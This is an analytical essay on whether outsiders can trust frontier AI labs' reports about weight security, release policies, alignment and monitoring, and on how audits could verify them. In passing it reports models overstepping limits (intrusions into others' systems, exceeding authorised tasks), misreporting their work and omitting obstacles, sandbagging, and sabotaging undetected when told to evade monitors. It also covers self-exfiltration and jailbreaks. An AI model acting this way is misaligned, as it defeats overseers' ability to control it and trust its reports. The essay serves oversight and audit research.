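# Trusting AI laboratories' own reports on risk: closed weights, release policies, alignment claims and independent audit

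## What AI laboratories report about themselves, and why outsiders depend on it

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are the best-known American ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is at most a year behind the best. The companies hold the records of training and testing and employ most of the people who can interpret those records. Most of what the public knows about the dangers of a frontier model therefore comes from the company that built and sells it.

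A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make it up. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and inspect its workings. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download. Others keep their weights closed, and customers use the model by sending requests to the developer's servers and receiving the outputs.

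Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A model that deletes files outside its task or cheats on a test is misaligned to that extent, even if nothing like malice is involved. Monitoring means recording and checking what models do in order to find such behaviour. People do some of this work, but other models do most of the bulk reading, often of the chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model writes while reasoning. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before a public release and sometimes without one.

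### The documents

A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safety findings. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties from its pre-release evaluations. For the level of risk, it referred back to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. A reader who wants to know the basis for the judgment on Opus 5 therefore has to consult the earlier assessment too. That may not explain much, since laboratories sometimes give few details about how they reached their results, as NPR found in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

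A risk report is a developer's periodic written judgment about all of its models and practices together. Anthropic wrote a pilot in 2025, a first full report in February 2026 and a second in August. The public does not get the whole text. Anthropic said it redacted passages from the pilot that would help people misuse models, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The February report's table of contents lists an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", immediately followed by an appendix on the security of model weights.

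A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version it dates to September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Developers can revise their own frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi read the third version as a plan that Anthropic may change at any time, leaving readers to rely on trust.

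A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's risk reports come close to this form. In a February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) goes further and builds its chapter on misalignment out of eight numbered claims. The third, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, rests on four sub-claims about experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular processes used for these models, and the company's alignment assessment. The numbering lets a critic name the step that fails. The chapter also lists limitations, including that models may recognise that they are being tested more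 often than the company believes.

### Four kinds of statement

In whichever document they appear, the reassuring statements concern four matters: the security of the weights, release, alignment and monitoring.

Laboratories' statements on weight security are about who has, or could get, a copy of a model's weights. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. They had used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic stated that nobody took model weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If that is right, the contractors could use the models for a few weeks but did not get copies of them.

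Release statements cover who may use a model and with what restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One piece of evidence was a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The comparison indicates improvement, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour remains or how much the flags missed.

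In the same overview, OpenAI said that it monitors for misalignment whenever an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools, and that it runs a similar system internally. It also conceded that the monitors have limits. When testers told Astra to evade them, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

### The argument

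Put together, these statements support an argument that anyone reassured by a laboratory's reports accepts, knowingly or not:

1. The weights are closed and protected, so nobody outside can run the model free of the laboratory's controls.
2. The laboratory holds risky models back, or releases them only with safeguards that work.
3. Tests and monitors show that the models behave as intended.
4. The laboratory's reports are truthful and complete.
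5. Therefore the risk is about what the laboratory says it is.

Premise 4 is the outsider's reason for believing the first three. The public cannot inspect the access controls, the release discussions or the monitoring logs. At most, a few reviewers chosen by the company can see some of this material. If premise 4 is false, the weights may still be safe and the models may still behave well, but outsiders no longer have grounds for thinking so.

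The argument also requires "truthful" to mean that the company's reports are accurate, not just that the company believes them. This is a much stronger requirement, because a company of good character can sincerely believe what it writes and still be wrong about its own systems.

Premise 2 covers less than it appears to, because a laboratory can still use a model internally while withholding it from the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The Next Web described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, noticeably better on many internal tasks, and not yet through the full set of pre-release tests. In its August report, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from misaligned models in external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. By the company's own account, then, most of this risk comes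 from internal use, which release decisions do not prevent and against which only premises 1 and 3 offer protection.

### What outsiders can see without permission

Anyone with an account can question a released model and publish the answers. This black-box access, which is limited to the model's outputs, provides good evidence of how the product behaves for customers. It reveals little about how the same model behaves without its safeguards, and nothing about models that are never released. Brundage and colleagues expect public testing to become less informative. Developers may keep dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, and they have reason to withhold details that criminals could exploit. More capable models may also deliberately score low on tests.

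Outsiders can compare a laboratory's published documents with one another without anyone's permission. On 26 October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In it, the company acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Readers can compare that statement with what the company writes about monitoring elsewhere.

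Leaks and departing employees reveal more about what happens inside the laboratories. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on twelve frontier launches and then resigned, writing that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him at length, along with Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of the critique correct. Robinson's main complaint was that he had met no colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Such testimony is valuable, but outsiders can't count on it, because it depends on who leaves, what they happened to work on and what they are willing to say.

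Incidents are the remaining source. When a model breaks into somebody else's computers, someone outside the laboratory may witness it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls three intrusions by Claude models that the company itself had disclosed on 30 July, and a further case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August from its own testing. An incident can also reveal internal decisions. OpenAI said that after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks to harden its systems. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from known incidents, because they do not know how many others went unnoticed.

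### Three ways a report can be wrong

A report can be false, selective or honestly mistaken, and a remedy for one of these faults may not fix another.

A laboratory might lie about its safeguards. For example, it might report that no employee can copy the model weights without a colleague's approval, when its managers know that the rule lapsed months ago. Heavy penalties for lying help, as do a safe channel for staff to report the lie and an examiner who tests the access controls directly instead of asking the managers about them.

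Suppose a laboratory runs twelve alignment tests and publishes only the nine that went well. Everything it publishes is true, so an examiner who checks the numbers will find no errors, and a law against false statements may not apply. The remedy is to specify what the report must contain before anyone knows the results, and to give someone outside the laboratory the right to see the full set of tests.

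Finally, suppose the laboratory reports that monitors check every internal session, but a software fault has been dropping one office's sessions without anyone noticing. Somebody has to go back to the raw records to find the error, preferably with different methods and assumptions. Penalties will not help much, because the staff already believe they are telling the truth. A duty to disclose everything will not help either, because they do not know about the fault.

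Of the three, honest mistakes are the best documented in 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where some 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reported that the same setting turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had nothing to alert them. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms. In August the company corrected its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It found no clearly concerning misuse in the old transcripts, but said that discovering the gap implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

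Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to discover a smaller error. The company had searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for intrusions by its models, but the search missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth intrusion in the missing set. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a later, wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

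Outsiders often cannot tell whether a laboratory's faulty account of itself was an honest mistake or a self-serving choice. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the intrusions were best understood as a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The episode appears in a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The public record of the retraction does not settle whether the letter gave Anthropic's sincere first reading or the one most favorable to the company.

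### Trusting and verifying

Trusting a statement means accepting it because of who made it. Verifying it, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, means confirming that the specific claim is true, which requires evidence other than the claim itself.

OpenAI volunteered that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and a company that publishes findings against its own interest deserves some trust. But disclosing one problem does not show that it has reported them all. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for caution. A developer may not fully understand the risks of what it has built, and it judges whether a model is safe enough while under commercial pressure to release it. The first reason would apply even if everyone at the company were honest and careful.

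A hurried reader may mistake some outside reviews for verification. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Reviewers in that position can check whether the conclusions follow from the stated facts, but not whether those facts are true. If the report omits a platform with its filters off, even a flawless check of the reasoning will miss it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different chapter, Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data, which allows a reviewer to check some of the company's statements against the underlying records. Outside reviews differ widely in this respect, so Brundage and colleagues propose grading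 audits by assurance level, according to how much the auditor still has to take on the company's word.

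## Closed weights: what outsiders cannot test, and how a security claim could be checked

When a laboratory calls its weights restricted, it may mean that outsiders cannot inspect the model or that thieves cannot take it. Either can be true without the other. An auditor could study the weights in a guarded room without making theft much easier, and a spy could copy the weights of a model that no honest outsider has examined, leaving the public no better informed.

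Restrictions on inspecting a model's weights limit how well anyone can check the laboratory's other claims. Somebody also has to check its claim that the weights are protected against theft.

### The ladder of access

At the lowest level of access, a tester has only the public interface with its filters on. The tester can check whether the product refuses a certain request and whether a known jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, works on it, but cannot see why it refuses. If the product refuses to help with a dangerous virus, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer.

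A developer can remove these layers for a tester by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. The tester can then measure dangerous abilities directly. If the model writes a working cyberattack, it has that ability, but a failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the tester may have prompted the model badly or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

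Access to a model's reasoning text helps evaluators detect deliberate underperformance. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped to establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also drew confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", so its conclusion depended partly on what the company told it.

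Testers can check a model more forcefully by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. If a model scores badly on a task and then does very well after a little fine-tuning, the first score probably understated its ability. Fine-tuning also shows how easily someone could remove the model's refusals. A thief with the weights could do the same, so any claim about how much harm a stolen model could do depends on such tests.

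A tester who has the weights can also read the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes an input. The tester can look for an internal signal that the model has recognised a test, suppress that signal and see whether the behaviour changes. Even with this access, researchers can still explain only part of what happens inside a large model.

The highest level of access includes training data and code, which let outsiders test claims about the model's history, for example that the developer kept test questions out of the training data or never rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning. Some of the most important claims still can't be tested this way, because they are about the company rather than the model. A model's weights and training code don't show whether staff read the monitoring alerts, for example. To check that, an auditor needs logs, governance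 records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues include the last two in the access they propose.

### What evaluators actually received

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveys them about outside testing. In the survey for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), companies could choose one of five levels to describe the deepest access that any evaluator had before release: the normal filtered interface, the interface without filters, a helpful-only or base model, fine-tuning without safety checks, and direct access to activations or weights.

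OpenAI and Meta chose the helpful-only model, and OpenAI added that it shows the chain of thought to evaluators who need it. Google chose the interface without filters. None of the published answers included access to fine-tuning or weights. The index gives no level for Anthropic, but it records that the UK AI Security Institute tested unreleased checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of misalignment and could read the full chain of thought. The Chinese developer Z.ai had not commissioned any outside tests of this kind. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

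An earlier round of the survey does not suggest that access is steadily deepening. In the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute for the generation of GPT-5 and Grok 4, xAI reported giving unnamed evaluators a helpful-only model for more than five weeks, and Z.ai reported the same depth of access with no limit on queries. The longest period of continuous access that Google reported fell from over three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to between two and three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

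The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a useful standard for comparison. Its examples of adequate access include activations, gradients (which show how small changes in the weights would change the output), logits (the scores the model gives to each possible next piece of text), chains of thought, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The 2026 answers mention only the last two.

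Some evaluators did receive other useful information. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of its monitor models. This is grey-box access, since the testers saw internal material without getting the weights. OpenAI said in the survey that this access made the institute's stress tests more rigorous. But OpenAI's outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, too late to inform the decision to begin that use.

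Whether evaluators need more than black-box access is disputed. One can argue that harm comes from what models do, so well-designed tests of their outputs should be enough. This is right for claims that a model can do something, because a single success proves it. But companies' reassuring claims are mostly that a model can't or wouldn't do something. To accept such a claim, a tester has to rule out bad prompting, deliberate underperformance and behaviour that appears only outside tests, and black-box access is poorly suited to this.

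Companies have a legitimate reason to restrict access to the weights, because anyone with access could leak them. But an auditor could examine the weights without taking them away, by submitting experiments to a machine on the company's premises and receiving only the measurements. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as showing certain material to a few members of the audit team on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

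The security objection is stronger at the highest levels of access. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that weights are a single digital artefact that a company can isolate, whereas knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. An auditor who studies the training code in a guarded room will still know what they learned after they leave.

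### How secure the weights are

RAND (2024), a research organisation that advises on public policy, interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory for its weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. A separate document, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), now covers the highest level, and its first revision concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare.

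| Level | Attackers that it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access |
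| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the store of weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Buildings and hardware planned years ahead |

The SL4 measure relies on the weights being large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the model out takes about 23 days, during which someone may notice.

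RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that says it meets SL3 is therefore reporting a judgment, and honest experts could disagree about it.

It is hard to find out which of RAND's security levels the laboratories have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave an estimate, apparently of where laboratories stand, but warned that "this is of course not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops. If so, those laboratories would fail a requirement of SL2, which RAND regards as mostly fundamentals and good industry practice. SL5 looks much further off. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for a national effort to achieve it, which would hardly be necessary if companies were close to reaching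 it on their own.

The insiders RAND considers are people, but a model might also copy itself out of the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a model with strong hacking skills, long-range autonomy and a propensity to do this could plausibly succeed. A laboratory that admits this possibility has to show that its defences hold against models already running on its own systems.

One way an outsider could check a security claim is to look for a general security certificate, which means that an assessor compared certain controls with a standard and found them in place. The certificate's value depends on its scope, because one for the customer-facing service may not cover the research cluster where staff work with the weights. Assessors also don't normally test the controls by trying to steal anything.

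In a penetration test, hired experts try to break in. Success proves that a weakness exists, but failure shows only that this team didn't find one with the time and budget it had. RAND's SL3 therefore requires an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the design and code, which also tests what an insider could do. Even such a team cannot fully stand in for a state that has stockpiled software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Real attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40 per cent.

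Inspectors on site can check things that documents do not show. They can count the copies of the weights, see whether everyone with access needs it, read a randomly chosen week of logs and search laptops for weights. They are less likely to find a skilled intruder. RAND reports that most persistent, well-resourced intrusions, the kind that states carry out, go undiscovered for years. A laboratory's statement that it knows of no theft is therefore weak evidence that no theft has happened, especially by the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

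At most, all of this can show that on a certain date, examiners with certain access and resources tried certain methods and failed to get the weights. That would still be far more informative than a claim that the company takes security seriously.

### Would publishing the weights solve the problem?

Open weights seem to remove both difficulties. Anyone can have nearly the highest level of access without asking permission, and nobody needs to steal weights that are already public. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, shows how much this helps.

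A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control what others do to the model afterwards. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) criticised earlier safety evaluations of open-weight models for testing only the released version, although determined attackers may fine-tune it to remove refusals or make it more dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI therefore trained it as an attacker would, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In the model card, OpenAI reported that the ordinary version fell short of its "High" capability threshold in every category it tracks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned version did not reach that threshold.

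METR (2025) was among the outside reviewers of the method. OpenAI restricted the reviewers' recommendations to better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities and additional evaluations, and it had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The reviewers initially received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had put through the same treatment.

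METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations but not on this one, so a model's ProtocolQA score might decide whether OpenAI would class it as High. OpenAI fixed faults in the test that had inflated scores, ran all the models again and added protocols with deliberate errors to the malicious training data. The review clearly improved the experiment. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one of the urgent ones as only partly addressed.

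METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI first replied that it decides by a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one.

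Once OpenAI had released the weights, nobody needed permission from OpenAI or METR to repeat the experiment. A university group with enough computing power can fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for biology, run ProtocolQA and publish the score. The group can show that OpenAI's measurements were too low, but not that OpenAI was wrong to place the model below High, because it doesn't know the threshold for High.

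Other claims are as hard to check as they would be for a closed model. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights of gpt-oss what data OpenAI trained it on, how OpenAI's staff use other models internally or whether anyone monitors that use. OpenAI also keeps its flagship models closed, so a thorough examination of gpt-oss provides little evidence about the systems that cause most concern.

Publishing weights brings these gains, but it is irreversible. If an outside researcher finds a dangerous capability in a closed model, the developer can withdraw the model or add a filter. If the weights are open, thousands of people may already have downloaded copies by the time the capability is found. METR notes a related risk that its review did not cover: a biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish the result for others to build on. Open weights are therefore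 a good means of verification for models that would be safe in anyone's hands, but a developer has to establish that a model is safe in this sense before publishing its weights.

### Proving that the audited model is the deployed model

Even if auditors get deep access to a closed model, their findings help customers only if customers receive the same model, which is not a safe assumption. In the 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the version that went through the final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google said no, and chose the option stating that it had documented all later changes. It added in a note that Gemini 3.1 Pro had undergone "very minor fine-tuning changes", which the model card did not mention.

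The simplest check is to compare behaviour. The auditor records how the tested model responds to a secret set of prompts and later sends the same prompts through the public interface. This would show whether the laboratory had substituted a very different model, but it could easily miss a small change, such as a new behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers.

Cryptography offers a stricter method, which does not require the developer to reveal the weights:

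1. The developer makes a commitment. It combines the weights *W* with a random number *r* and feeds them to a hash function *H*, such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. It then publishes the result, *c* = *H*(*W*, *r*). Nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from *c*, or to find different weights that give the same *c*.
2. The auditor tests the model in secure hardware, a processor that encrypts part of its memory so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read or alter what runs there. A program that both sides have inspected loads *W* and *r*, recomputes the hash and stops unless it equals *c*. It then runs the auditor's tests. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer need not see the test questions.
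3. The processor attests to what it has done. It holds a secret signing key that its manufacturer vouches for, and with this key it signs a record containing *c*, a hash of the program, the results and a fresh random number from the auditor. The random number prevents the developer from passing off an old record as a new one.
4. The servers that answer customers load the model in the same way and sign records of their own. If these contain the same *c*, the servers loaded the weights that the auditor tested.

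The proof is reliable only if the hardware is secure. Researchers with physical access to processors of this type have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, and a laboratory has physical access to its own servers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics instead of trust in the chip, could in principle show that an answer came from the committed weights. For large models, they still take far more computing than producing the answer.

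The same weights can also behave differently depending on the developer's hidden instructions, the tools the model can use and the filters around it, so the commitment has to cover these as well. Any change to the weights, however small, produces a completely different hash. Google's minor fine-tuning would have changed *c*, and so would compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run. An auditor who sees a mismatch learns that something has changed but not whether it matters, and has to repeat the tests or take the developer's word.

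More seriously, a matching record covers only the servers that produce it. It cannot show that the developer isn't running another model elsewhere, such as an unreleased one for its own researchers. To rule that out, an auditor would need a reliable inventory of the company's chips and some account of what each was doing. Brundage and colleagues say that only the highest of their assurance levels could rule out significant deception, and they judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. None of these records would reveal a theft either, because copying a file doesn't change its hash.

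## Release policies: what holding a model back does and does not show

A release policy is a developer's decision about who may use a model, for which purposes and from what date. In a general release, anyone who accepts the developer's terms can use the model, usually with filters on. In a staged release, the developer expands access in steps, starting with fewer users, weaker versions or fewer functions. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing larger and larger versions over several months. In a release to selected partners, only organisations the developer has chosen or vetted can use the model. Only the developer's staff can use a model kept for internal use.

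In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted some of their most capable models, citing safety. A company that turns down revenue in this way looks trustworthy, and readers may believe its other statements more readily.

### Three models held back in 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to its statement, quoted by the programmer Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, it first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to refine them on a less risky model.

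The public got a model of the same class nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, and released Mythos 5 to its existing partners. In October, Anthropic opened a verification programme with three tiers of access, and any security team could apply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November business customers could use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the programme.

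OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a few organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, but held back the model's advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers received the cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

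OpenAI has since tightened some of these limits. In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, first to Daybreak Red, a smaller group that carries out simulated attacks, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Later that month it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter default limits. OpenAI acknowledged that the new model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

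OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. On 28 September, it said that it had dropped plans for an October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without asking and had sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

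GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its misreporting, so outsiders would need that model's scores on the same tests to judge how much OpenAI had improved on it before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

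### Withholding as a costly signal

The argument for trusting a company that holds a model back is roughly that it gave up revenue because the model was dangerous, so it must care about safety. By this reasoning, a company that cares about safety will be candid about its risks, so its statements about alignment and monitoring should be believed too.

The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of inference in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose an employer cannot tell which applicants are able. A degree raises a graduate's total pay by $50,000, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to a cost of $30,000 for an able student and $70,000 for a less able one. Only able students will find the degree worthwhile, so the employer can use it to identify them, even if they learned nothing useful. If the degree becomes easier and the less able students' cost falls to $40,000, both groups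 will earn it and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

Withholding a model can work in the same way. Let *R* be the revenue that the company gives up, *B* the value of the reputation it gains, and *H* the value that a sincere company places on preventing harm. A company that cares only about its image will withhold the model if *B* > *R*, and a sincere company will withhold it if *B* + *H* > *R*. When *B* < *R* < *B* + *H*, only the sincere company withholds, so observers can distinguish the two. When *R* < *B*, both withhold, and observers can't tell them apart by that decision.

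In practice these amounts vary and outsiders do not know them, so withholding a model can only change the probability that a company is sincere. Suppose 100 companies have risky models, and 50 are sincere while the other 50 are driven by image. If 60 per cent of the sincere companies and 20 per cent of the image-driven ones withhold their models, 30 of the 40 companies that withhold are sincere. An observer who initially thought a company was 50 per cent likely to be sincere should therefore raise that to 75 per cent after seeing it withhold a model.

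If scarce computing power or the prospect of publicity makes it easy to withhold a model, and half of the image-driven companies do so, 25 of them withhold alongside the same 30 sincere companies. The probability that such a company is sincere is 30/55, or about 55 per cent, which is barely higher than before it withheld the model.

Anyone who counts withheld models as evidence about a company's sincerity also has to count the risky models that companies release. With the first set of numbers, 20 sincere companies and 40 image-driven ones release a risky model, so a risky release lowers the probability that a company is sincere to 33 per cent.

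OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, may be such a case. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged the model nearly as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final safeguards before release.

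### How much the restraint cost

According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to release Mythos in February but postponed wide access by four months to strengthen its protections. OpenAI was selling a comparable model to the public for part of that time. This suggests a substantial loss for Anthropic, though the amount can't be calculated from the length of the delay or OpenAI's launch.

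Anthropic may have lost less by delaying Mythos's public release than the delay implies. The announcement attracted much attention, and the company gained well-known partners and briefed governments. If its chips were already fully occupied, serving Mythos to the public would also have displaced other paid work. Chip shortages do limit what laboratories can sell. Transformer reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek said a lack of high-end computing severely restricted its service for V4 Pro. Anthropic did not give a shortage as its reason for restricting Mythos. It expanded its computing agreement with Amazon that spring, but a fast-growing company would do so with or without a shortage. Records of chip use and unmet demand from those months would help show whether Anthropic was short of chips.

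Limiting Astra's cyber functions probably cost OpenAI less, because it kept selling the rest of the model and could still serve vetted security customers. However, OpenAI's safety overview mentions the "significant compute cost" of monitoring customers' use for misaligned behaviour, and the company warned users that false alarms from its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

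OpenAI lost a new flagship model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work might also have driven customers away, so OpenAI may have given up less revenue than a successful launch would have earned.

### Whether the risk was the reason

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that Anthropic had other motives. He said "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify one group's control of AI, and likened the Mythos announcement to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and within five months it was limiting Astra's cyber functions for much the same reason.

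There is good evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities the model had found in important software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Willison considered the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. But this evidence does not show why Anthropic held the model back, because a company seeking publicity would also choose to hold back a model with impressive abilities.

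The timing of the later release somewhat supports Anthropic's explanation. The company said in April that it needed better safeguards. On 28 May it claimed "swift progress" on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), and on 9 June it called them robust enough for a general release. Critics could also explain this sequence by arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or relaxed its standards as competition grew. If Anthropic had said in April what test results it would require before a general release, outsiders could have compared the June results with those requirements.

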